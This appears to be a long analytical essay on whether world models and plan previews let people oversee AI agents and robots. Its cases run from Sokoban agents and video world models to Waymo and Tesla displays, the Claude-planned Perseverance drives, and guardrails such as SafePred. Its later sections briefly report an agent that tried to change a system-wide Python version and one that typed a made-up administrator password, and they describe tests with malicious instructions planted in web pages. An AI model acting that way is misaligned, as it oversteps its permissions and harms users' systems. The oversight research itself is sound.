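In the mug example, the world model, the objective and the planner are separate pieces of software. Engineers can run the world model on any sequence of actions, including ones the planner rejected. If it predicts the spill, the prediction isn't at fault. They can then compare the scores, 2.4 for dragging the mug and 1.6 for lifting it, and see that the objective ignores the spill. If the latent state shows the spill, a 1-point penalty for spilling would cut the score for dragging to 1.4, and the planner would lift the mug without retraining.

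If a robot with a model-free policy knocked over a glass while dragging a mug, the policy would have output only a few numbers for the motors. Engineers couldn't tell from these numbers whether the network had failed to detect the glass or had never learned to avoid spills, and the two faults need different repairs.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much an agent's internal computation helps an observer predict what the agent will do. They tested four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, search with a world model. A third, DRC, is a recurrent network that has no explicit world model but behaves as if it plans. The fourth, IMPALA, is an ordinary model-free agent.

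A separate network had to predict each agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the network succeeded 40% of the time when it received only the current board and action, and 87% when it also received the line of play that the search had visited most. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

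The researchers also painted a random tile blue, which had no effect on reward, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. Plans improved these predictions for MuZero and Thinker, but hidden activations didn't help for DRC and IMPALA, probably because those agents had no reason to represent the tile. The coffee robot might not represent the vase for the same reason. Developers can train an explicit world model to predict things that don't affect reward, as Chung and colleagues did by giving their MuZero a model that predicts the whole board. The original MuZero's model doesn't do this, so the result doesn't show that its plans would be as informative.

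Developers can also preview a model-free agent's behavior by training a separate world model and running the policy inside it. In the same study, when the world model was poor, this method predicted actions less accurately than reading a planner's own plan did. The results for predicting events were mixed.

### High reward from inaccurate rollouts

Planners seldom rely on a world model alone. MuZero, for example, depends heavily on its policy network to guide the search. If the policy and value networks largely determine the decision, people who watch the rollouts are inspecting the wrong part of the agent. The world model is also a neural network, and its internal workings may be as opaque as any policy's.

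Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined this problem in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, published in October 2026. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $a$ an action, $f$ the real dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned dynamics. The function $r$ gives the latent state that the encoder produces when the world is in state $s$. The first condition is that encoding the state and then predicting gives the same result as letting the world change and then encoding the new state. The second condition, that different states get different latent states, rules out an encoder that gives every state the same encoding.

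Latent rollout consistency, or LRC, measures how nearly a model meets the first condition over $H$ steps:

$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

The score compares the predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ with $z_H$, the encoding of what really happened after the same actions. A score of 100% means the prediction was exact, 0% means it was no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means it was worse.

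The researchers tested three models on three simulated tasks. DreamerV3 learns from reward and from reconstructing its observations, TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstruction, and LeWorldModel uses neither. The tasks were Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright), CartPole (swinging up a pole by moving the cart beneath it) and Reacher (bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). The researchers trained each model on each task from images and, separately, from the simulator's true state, with four training runs per combination. They then measured LRC on 1,000 recordings per task, in which a random process chose the actions.

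DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards from images even though their rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. The table gives some of the CartPole results, including those for versions that received the true velocities along with a single image.

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
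| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

When given an image and velocities, TD-MPC2 made almost worthless predictions 30 steps ahead, but it earned nearly as much reward as when given the true state. LeWorldModel predicted far better from the same input but failed the task. It has no policy or value network, so it has to plan the whole swing from its predictions, and the swing takes longer than 30 steps.

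Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest two explanations for the high rewards. Training on reward may allow shortcuts that work only for the task, or the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that compensates for the faulty dynamics model. The experiments don't test either explanation directly. A simpler possible explanation for DreamerV3 is that it acts directly from its policy network, so a bad rollout can't affect its choice when it selects an action.

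The low scores may also exaggerate the problem. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own behaviour, while the test used random actions. LeWorldModel had an advantage because half its training data came from the same random process. Rollouts of the plans an agent would choose may therefore be more accurate than the rollouts tested, but this doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know what alternative plans would cause. The paper's claim that none of the models solved a task by modelling its dynamics faithfully is also too strong, since LeWorldModel came very close on CartPole when it received the true state.

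Probes gave more favorable results than LRC did. Their errors for positions were mostly between 0% and 7% of the shuffled-label control's error. Their errors for velocities were between 3% and 22%, and were clearly higher for models given images, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Small velocity errors compound over a rollout.

As with the robot that poured rice, accurate readings of the present didn't guarantee accurate predictions. In a simulation with no learned model, the researchers added noise to the planner's predicted transitions but left the encoding of the current state intact. Probes still decoded that state perfectly, but reward and LRC both fell.

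### World models hidden in model-free agents

A model-free agent may contain a world model even if nobody designed one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must contain one if it can reliably reach a wide enough range of goals. The theorem covers agents that take a goal as input, such as a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and achieve every such goal with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance of success. It assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other.

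The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For instance, one goal could require a certain movement to break the vase in at most $k$ of its attempts, and the other could require it to break the vase more often. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches goals reveals how likely the movement is to break the vase. If the true probability of an outcome is $P$ and the extracted estimate is $\hat P$, then

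$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate for an outcome with a true probability of 50% is accurate to within about 7.5 percentage points. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, the margin is about 1.5 points, so the extracted model could assign it a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues point out that agents needn't learn rare transitions, but reviewers are often looking for rare accidents. They also prove that nothing can be extracted from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

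In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted models still had low average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything.

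Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use this result for safety by extracting a world model from a capable agent, even in an environment the overseers don't understand. But the theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan. The method also needs a list of possible states, which nobody has for an environment such as a kitchen.

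Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, asked the narrower question of what outcome an agent expected when it chose an action. They studied agents that learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. Suppose the coffee robot leaves the kitchen and comes to a fork. Both corridors reach the desk in the same time, but only one contains the vase. The Q-value of leaving the kitchen is the same whichever corridor the robot will take, so a reviewer can't tell from it which one the robot expects to use. Yau and colleagues conclude that no general method can recover intended outcomes from such an agent after training.

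Their solution is to record the expectations during training. A "belief map" $H$ stores how often the agent expects to reach each later state and take each action there, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these expected visits by their rewards $R$ and adding them up gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{s', a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\, R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

The equation holds throughout training if the agent stores a separate number for each situation and both $H$ and $Q$ start at zero. It isn't guaranteed to hold for deep networks. In blackjack, the map helped show that a poorly trained agent stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21.

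*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ambiguity often disappears when an agent learns many goals, because each goal's Q-values further constrain where an action can lead. In a finite, deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. If outcomes are random, the general result requires at least as many goals as states.

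Letcher and colleagues extract a world model from an agent by searching for dynamics that make its Q-values consistent with one another. They tried this on a two-jointed arm that had learned only four goals, all about the position of its fingertip. The Q-values were fairly inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. A new policy trained entirely inside that model was nearly optimal at reaching a target velocity, which the original agent had never been rewarded for.

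This is strong evidence that value networks can hold detailed predictions, and it makes the compensation that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest more plausible. But the method needs the agent's Q-values and reward functions, and the tests used small environments. In one of them, the models extracted from two agents with different goals were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real environment. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had learned similar models, but the extraction method could also have caused the shared error.

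### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside DRC, the recurrent Sokoban agent. DRC has no explicit world model, yet it plays Sokoban better than MuZero. They guessed that, for each square of the board, DRC might represent the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off. They trained linear probes to read these directions from the network's activations at each square's position. The probes did far better than probes given only the board.

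The readings, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes often had gaps or other flaws at first, but improved when the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting. In some levels, the agent appeared to try an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one.

To test whether these plans controlled the agent, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials when the route was for itself, depending on the layer they changed, and in 56% to 81% when it was for a box. Changes of the same size based on random probes worked in 28% to 34% of trials for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

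Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced how a similar network builds its plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold future moves, and that some weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. Other signals stop a planned path at walls and targets. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

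They also had less success than Bush and colleagues in using probes to steer the agent's own movements, succeeding on 21% of ordinary moves. Editing the channels directly raised this to 53%. The figures are low partly because the channels for the agent's movements matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.

These studies show that a model-free agent can be partly readable, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A Sokoban board is a small grid, and DRC's activations have the same layout, so the researchers knew where to look for each square. They still had to guess which facts the agent would represent. With a household robot's network, researchers would have much less guidance about where to look and which facts to look for, and a plan made up of moves might not include effects such as the broken vase.

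### Does changing the prediction change the action?

The test suggested earlier for probes works for both kinds of agent. It involves changing the prediction that people read and seeing whether the plan changes. If the plan doesn't change, the prediction may still be accurate, but it doesn't explain the action. Similarly, some language-model agents make forecasts that don't affect what they do.

World action models are robot systems that generate a short video of the future along with the actions, so they seem to offer a ready-made preview. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared versions with and without video generation at run time on simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The version that skipped the video succeeded 91.8% of the time, and two versions that generated it succeeded 90.6% and 91.3% of the time. Removing video prediction from training lowered success to 83.8%.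 Learning to predict video evidently improved success, but generating a video before acting made little difference.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, found that access to a predicted future made a larger difference to robots' success in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers changed things such as the camera angle and lighting, robots whose actions could draw on the prediction succeeded 67.7% of the time, compared with 53.8% for robots without access to it.

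The robot succeeded almost as often without the finished video. The network makes the video by sharpening random noise over ten passes. Zhou and colleagues stopped it after the first pass, when the predicted frames were still pure noise, and found that the other nine passes added at most 1.8 percentage points to success in any of four tests. The actions depended on features that the network had computed before there was any picture for a person to look at. The same features may shape the finished video, so it could still be informative, but a reviewer can't assume that the robot acts because of what the video shows.

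The video and the actions can also disagree. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the share of generated videos that showed a completed task rose from 18% to 50% during training. A separate world model, given the actions paired with those videos, predicted completion in only 6% to 13% of cases. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, found that agreement between the predicted actions and the predicted changes distinguished successful attempts from failures on many tasks, so a mismatch could serve as a warning. In one episode described in *GreenWAM* (2026), the robot's predicted frames correctly showed it leaving the blocks in the wrong order, but in an unfamiliar scene, the frames differed from what happened.

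Other designs make the action depend more directly on the prediction. The system in *From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (2026) computes its action from the difference between the current image and a predicted one. Replacing the predicted image with a copy of the current one, or with a noisy copy, worsened performance. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) describes a finer test that disturbs predictions of the near, middle or more distant future separately. Before the robot touched an object, the middle and distant predictions mattered more.

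| System | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, model-free | The agent's planned route | Agent followed the new route in 90% to 99% of trials |
| DRC, model-free | The planned route for a box | Agent followed the new route in 56% to 81% of trials |
| World action model (Zhou and colleagues) | Left the predicted video as noise | Success fell by at most 1.8 points |
| *From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* | Replaced the predicted image | Performance fell |

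On this evidence, a model-free agent can pass the test more clearly than a robot that displays its predicted future. But the comparison is uneven, because the Sokoban researchers replaced one clear plan with another and watched what the agent did, while the robot researchers mostly removed or damaged a prediction and measured success. A closer match to the Sokoban experiment would be to show the robot's action network a clear video of the mug going left instead of right and see whether the arm follows it.

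Yau and colleagues' agent chooses actions from its Q-values and, by design, never uses its belief map, so editing the map does not change its actions. The map can still help people understand the agent because the same experience updates both the map and the Q-values.

Failing the test doesn't always mean an agent ignores its world model. In the mug example, replacing the predicted spill with an upright glass leaves the action unchanged because the objective has no term for spills. To see that the planner uses its predictions, engineers would have to change something the objective does score, such as the mug's predicted distance from the tray. Richens and colleagues warn about using the test as proof that an agent has a world model, because expecting an agent to respond competently to such changes comes close to assuming it already has a causal model.

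When a planner scores only its predicted states, its predictions about anything the objective measures necessarily affect its choice of action. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's version of LeWorldModel, for example, a probe converted each predicted latent state into physical quantities such as the pole's angle, and the planner scored those quantities. A reviewer could therefore read the numbers that determined the choice. This is the clearest advantage of an explicit world model, but it weakens once developers add a policy network to propose plans or a value network to judge what happens after the rollout ends.

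## Plan previews in cars, robots and a Mars rover

Some autonomous machines already show people what they are about to do, but few show what they predict will happen as a result. For the robot arm with the mug, a perception display would outline the mug and the glass the camera has detected. An intention display would draw the path the arm will take. An outcome display would show the glass lying on its side afterwards. Most machines in everyday use have only perception and intention displays, so the person at the screen has to work out the consequences.

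### What Waymo shows its riders

Waymo (2019) described a passenger screen in its driverless taxis that showed a simplified view of what the sensors detect, plus short messages such as "yielding to pedestrians" for moments when a rider might wonder why the car has stopped. A green line marked the car's intended path, according to *Trusting Driverless Cars*, a Google Design interview with Waymo's design lead Ryan Powell from around the same time. Neither description mentions a forecast of where pedestrians will walk or how close the car will pass to them.

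Waymo designed the screen mainly to reassure people. Powell's team first drew nearby cars from the raw points measured by the taxi's laser sensor. The laser reflects only off surfaces that face it, so the cars looked half-finished, and the designers worried that riders would doubt the system. They replaced the points with flat blue rectangles. The sensor was working properly, so the change probably prevented unwarranted doubt, but it also hid which parts of each car the sensor had registered. A change like this can raise trust without helping anyone notice a real detection error.

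Newer versions of the screen can show even less. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes a "Calm Mode" that dims the screen and leaves only minimal trip information. The car's voice assistant, based on Google's Gemini, can pass on a request to pull over, but it has no access to real-time driving data, so it can't look up why the car has just braked.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car. A separate layer of onboard software then verifies those trajectories. The model passes information between its parts both as learned vectors, which people can't read, and as explicit, labelled objects that people can read. Waymo's descriptions of the model and the car's screen don't explain how the two are connected. If the screen uses those objects, it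 shows part of the information the car uses to drive, but not the vectors.

Waymo's most detailed predictions are for engineers. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces artificial camera and laser data, for example to simulate the taxi avoiding a vehicle going the wrong way. The taxi's software drives billions of virtual miles that riders never see. This is closer to Hibbard's 2012 proposal to test an agent's design before deployment than to a preview of a particular journey.

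### What Tesla shows its drivers

A Tesla driver, unlike a Waymo rider, is legally and practically in charge. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's Model Y owner's manual describes a touchscreen view of the road that shows vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs, and highlights the objects the system is "actively controlling for". A support page with the same title adds that a blue line represents the driving path. The screen therefore shows both what the system has detected and where it plans to drive, as Waymo's does.

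Tesla cautions that the view may not show everything the system takes into account, including some of the camera data the car uses. The software's design makes this plausible. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described a single network trained from the sensors to the controls. Such a network doesn't need a list of pedestrians to steer. The pedestrians on the screen could come from an extra output, much like a probe, though the article doesn't describe how Tesla generates the display. The screen may omit a cyclist who affects the steering or show one who doesn't.

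In the manual, Tesla also discourages drivers from treating the display as a forecast, warning them never to predict when or where the car will stop or continue through an intersection because its behaviour may appear inconsistent. The car changes lanes without the driver's prior approval, which Tesla's older Navigate on Autopilot could require. The driver can veto a lane change only by taking over or cancelling it.

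The driver has little time to veto a plan. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres per second, so it would reach the end of a blue line extending 50 metres ahead in 3.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and start braking would have used up 21 of those metres. Drivers also have to look away from the road to see the screen, and the cabin camera triggers a warning if they do that repeatedly.

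### Trust and takeover in driving studies

Older simulator experiments suggest that trust is a poor measure of whether a display works. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers ride in a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw a continuous indicator of how well the car could cope. These drivers trusted the car less than the others did, but took over faster when they needed to, which was the response that mattered most for safety. They also spent more time looking away from the road.

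In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested spoken messages played just before a simulated car braked by itself. Messages that only announced the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also increased negative feelings. A display that shows only the intended action may therefore be worse than one that also gives the reason.

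In two online studies, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) found that using augmented reality to colour in the objects a car had recognised made people more aware of the situation while keeping mental effort low (*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles*). Knowing what is around the car helps a person take over, but none of these three experiments tested whether it also helps them detect that a predicted outcome is wrong.

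### Drawing a robot arm's next movement

A robot arm can wait while someone inspects its plan, so an intention display is more likely to work. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested a headset that drew a proposed movement over the wearer's view of the real robot. The 32 participants judged whether each movement would hit blocks on a table. The headset raised accuracy by 16% and cut the time taken by 62% compared with the next best display.

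The headset helped because the question was about geometry. People could see the blocks and the arm's planned path, so they only had to check whether the two overlapped. In the mug example, such a preview might well show that the arm will touch the glass, but not whether the glass will then slide or tip over. It also can't help with consequences that happen out of sight. Reviewers would have to predict for themselves everything that happens after the first contact.

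### Videos that always end in success

A video generator can fill in those later events, but the video may show things the robot can't do. In *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026) gave a general video model with 14 billion parameters images of a task's start and goal, and the model generated the frames between them. In some of the videos, objects teleported or dissolved into blur.

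In a video made this way, the researchers supply the last frame, which shows the goal, so every plan appears to succeed. Only the frames in between could reveal a problem.

The researchers compared two ways to turn a video into actions on PushT, a block-pushing task. One estimated the actions directly from the frames. The other, their own GVP-WM, searched for a sequence of latent states and actions that reached the goal, stayed close to the video, and followed the predictions of a separate world model. Each success rate below comes from 50 attempts at goals 25 steps away.

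| Source of the video | Actions taken directly from the video | GVP-WM |
|---|---|---|
| General video model | 0% | 56% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations | 10% | 80% |
| Expert's behaviour | 52% | 98% |

The last row matters most for human review. An expert's video shows a plan that works, but the direct method failed about half the time when it tried to reproduce it. Even if a reviewer had correctly approved everything in the video, the robot would often have done something else.

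GVP-WM succeeds more often partly because it can depart from the video, but this makes the video a less reliable preview of what the robot will do. Decoding the corrected latent states would give a more faithful preview, subject to the usual decoder errors. The general model's videos also weren't necessary for good control. An ordinary search with the same world model and no video succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 56% for GVP-WM with those videos, though the search took 277 seconds of planning per episode and GVP-WM took 86. At 80 steps, GVP-WM succeeded 4% of the time with the general model's videos and 36% with the expert's.

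### Forecasting how a robot policy will behave

Before a policy controls a real robot, developers can also run it inside a video world model, even if the policy itself is model-free. The policy responds to each generated frame, and a person or another AI model then judges whether the robot in the video completed the task.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used an adapted version of the company's Veo video generator to forecast how a two-armed robot would act. The team compared these forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the robot's policy and five tasks. The system predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes edited to add new objects or backgrounds. It also exposed some unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

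In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (October 2026), Scardecchia and Yang tested how closely forecasts from several designs of world model matched reality. They ran three robot policies on 17 tasks inside each model, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged success from the generated videos. They then calculated the correlation between simulated and real success rates, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

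All the models generate a frame by gradually removing noise, which takes less computation with fewer sampling steps. The designs differ in how their encoder and decoder were trained.

| Training of the encoder and decoder | Correlation, 10 sampling steps | Correlation, 2 sampling steps |
|---|---|---|
| General images only | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Further training to reconstruct robot images | 0.51 | 0.21 |
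| Same, with a decoder that also sees an earlier frame | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Same decoder, plus training to identify the action between two frames | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Same decoder, plus training to make the next latent state predictable | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The extra training turned a nearly useless forecast into a useful one with two sampling steps, but its advantage with ten is uncertain. The estimates have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.10, each design had only one training run in this test, and the encoder and decoder trained on general images did as well as one of the improved versions. Even a correlation of 0.62 leaves about 62% of the variation in real success unexplained, since $1 - 0.62^2 \approx 0.62$.

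Even with a high correlation, the video of any particular attempt could be wrong. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of simulated attempts and 80% of real ones, but the simulated failures are random and unrelated to the real ones. The simulation would then show a failure for only 20% of the attempts that really fail. Such forecasts are good enough for choosing between two policies, but someone who used them to approve plans one at a time would let through four out of five bad ones.

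The improved decoder could also mislead a reviewer. Scardecchia and Yang gave it access to the first real frame during a rollout, which improved the pictures and meant the latent states needed to carry only what changes. But if the predicted latent state omits the glass, the decoder might copy it from the first frame and show it upright after the arm should have knocked it over. The decoder relied more on the earlier frame as training put more weight on making latent states predictable.

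Predictions also get worse in new places and over longer periods. The pixel error of the model in the table's last row nearly doubled on videos from unfamiliar robot setups and reached 2.7 times its ordinary level at the end of the longest rollouts.

### The AI-planned drives of Perseverance

Of these cases, NASA's Perseverance rover had the most careful review. On 8 and 10 December 2025 it drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's model Claude. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), calls them the first AI-planned drives on another world. JPL engineers normally set the waypoints, the points where the rover takes up new instructions. They couldn't steer it live because a signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars.

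Working from orbital photographs and slope data, Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that the engineers had first supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude criticised and revised its own waypoints, then wrote the commands in the rover's specialised programming language.

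The engineers ran those commands through the simulation they use every day, a virtual copy of the rover. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to check that the commands were compatible with the flight software, project the rover's positions and predict hazards along the way. This gave reviewers a forecast of what the commands would cause, which the car screens did not. The forecast came from a simulator separate from Claude, and neither account describes Claude searching for routes that scored well in it, so there is less reason to expect that the chosen plan scored well because of the simulator's errors.

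A simulator can check hundreds of thousands of variables and still miss soft sand that is absent from its terrain data. In the one correction that Anthropic describes, the rover's drivers divided part of the route more finely than Claude had, because ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. Anthropic calls the changes minor.

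People also set part of the route, although JPL's announcement describes it as made without the input of human planners. In NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, a map of the second drive marks a short opening stretch that the drivers chose from the rover's images of the ground ahead. The map also shows the planned route alongside the one the rover took.

The rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints, so the rover doesn't follow the approved line exactly. The map shows "keep-in zones", which AutoNav isn't allowed to leave. The engineers approve this boundary, so the rover can replan within it without needing new approval. A boundary works well when the danger depends mainly on location. It would be harder to draw one for the robot arm, which can carry the mug safely or spill the water within the same few centimetres.

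The drivers can also inspect the rover's choices afterwards. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation that helps them understand why the software chose one path over another. Black lines show the paths the rover was evaluating from moment to moment. Because the drivers see the animation only after the drive, they can use it to improve the next plan but not to stop the drive it shows.

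Both drives succeeded, but two drives are too few to show how reliable the planning is or how often reviewers would catch a serious mistake. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve their route-planning time. If they spent less time comparing each route with ground photographs, they could lose the check that led to the route correction in the sand.

### Time, stakes and the cost of waiting

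The cases differ most in how long a person can take to decide.

| Case | Time for human review | Consequence of approving a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxi | Almost none, since software checks the trajectories | A collision, possibly with permanent injuries |
| Tesla with a supervising driver | A few seconds at most | The same |
| Robot arm with a headset preview | As long as the arm can wait | Usually damaged objects, but injuries if someone is in reach |
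| Policy tested in generated video | No fixed limit | A bad policy reaches a real robot, where further tests may stop it |
| Perseverance | Enough for simulation and expert review | Possible loss of a rover that nobody can repair |

A parked rover is usually safe, so its team can delay a drive until they are satisfied with the plan. A car in traffic can't wait for approval, and stopping suddenly may itself cause a crash. The stakes alone don't explain this difference, because a mistake with the rover could be as irreversible as a car crash, although it wouldn't injure anyone. In 2009 the rover's predecessor, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

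The pace of decisions also limits human review. The second Mars drive took two and a half hours, while a car at 50 km/h would cover the same 246 metres in about 18 seconds. If the car updated its plan ten times a second, it would produce about 180 plans over that distance and 36,000 in an hour. Nobody could examine each one as the JPL engineers examined theirs. People can still review the driving system in simulation before it goes on the road, or set limits for software to enforce. If they were asked to approve a constant stream of plans, they would probably start approving them out of habit, as happens among users of software agents.

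## Predicted consequences as a check on software agents

Software agents operate a computer to carry out requests such as booking a flight or fixing a program. Most of their actions can wait a few seconds for a check. Much of what they work with is already text, so a language model can predict the result of an action in words that a reviewer can read without a decoder.

### How a language model predicts what an action will do

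Suppose an agent is about to click "Delete" in a file manager. A language model given a text description of the screen and the proposed click might predict that a confirmation box will appear, and that confirming will erase the only copy of a report. The model does not need to be trained on recordings of this particular computer, because the text it learned from describes how many programs behave. Systems such as WebDreamer used predictions like these to find actions likely to complete a task, and newer systems use them to stop harmful actions.

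The forecast usually comes from a separate request to a language model, even if the same model runs the agent. Like a separate video model's prediction of the broken vase, the forecast can warn a reviewer about a consequence but can't show why the agent chose the action.

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail of this kind. They had seen an agent try to get a project running by changing the computer's system-wide Python version. That would have fixed the immediate problem, so a check on immediate effects would probably have allowed it. But other software depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could have required reinstalling the system.

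SafePred checks each action before the agent carries it out:

1. The world model, a language model, receives the current screen as text, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety rules.
2. It predicts what will change on the screen. It also predicts the longer-term effect, such as whether the action advances the task or does something hard to undo.
3. It lists the rules that the action would break, and the system converts the list into a risk score.
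4. If the score is below a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise the system returns the action with an explanation, and the agent revises both the action and its plan.

SafePred makes its long-term prediction in a single judgment because the researchers considered step-by-step predictions of changing screens too unreliable. SafePred's check is automated, but it can lead the agent to involve a person. In one test, the agent was about to type a made-up administrator password into a command. After SafePred warned it, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for someone to type the real one.

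The researchers tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OS-Harm is a set of tasks in desktop programs, and WASP tests whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in web pages. HarmonyGuard, the system compared with SafePred in the table, checks actions against rules without predicting their consequences.

| | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
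| OS-Harm, complied with safety rules | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm, completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP, complied with safety rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP, completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

These large improvements are weak evidence that SafePred foresees delayed harm. The researchers class every attack in WASP as an immediate risk. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks, and the agent already complied in 41 of those without a guardrail. SafePred raised that to 44, so only three tasks provide direct evidence of longer foresight. A general instruction to be safe also raised compliance to 44, but the agent then completed only one of those tasks.

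SafePred was also only slightly better than other guardrails at labelling recorded actions as safe or unsafe. It was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for another guardrail that makes no predictions. Some of its benefit probably comes from the advice it returns with a rejected action. Without that advice, the agent still complied in all 44 long-term tasks but completed only seven of them, down from ten with no guardrail.

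The checks nearly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and tripled the time per task. Chen and colleagues found that SafePred often failed when its rules didn't clearly separate dangerous signs from harmless ones. A person reading the same forecast might object to something that no rule mentions.

### Optional forecasts and enforced checks

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, from November 2026, tests this approach more broadly. The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast but didn't have to act on it. In the third, a gate checked every eligible action and returned risky ones for revision, as SafePred does.

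The table shows results on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office tasks. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent uses tools, files or information it isn't allowed to use. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Agent's model | Safety: no forecasts | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: no forecasts | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
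| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

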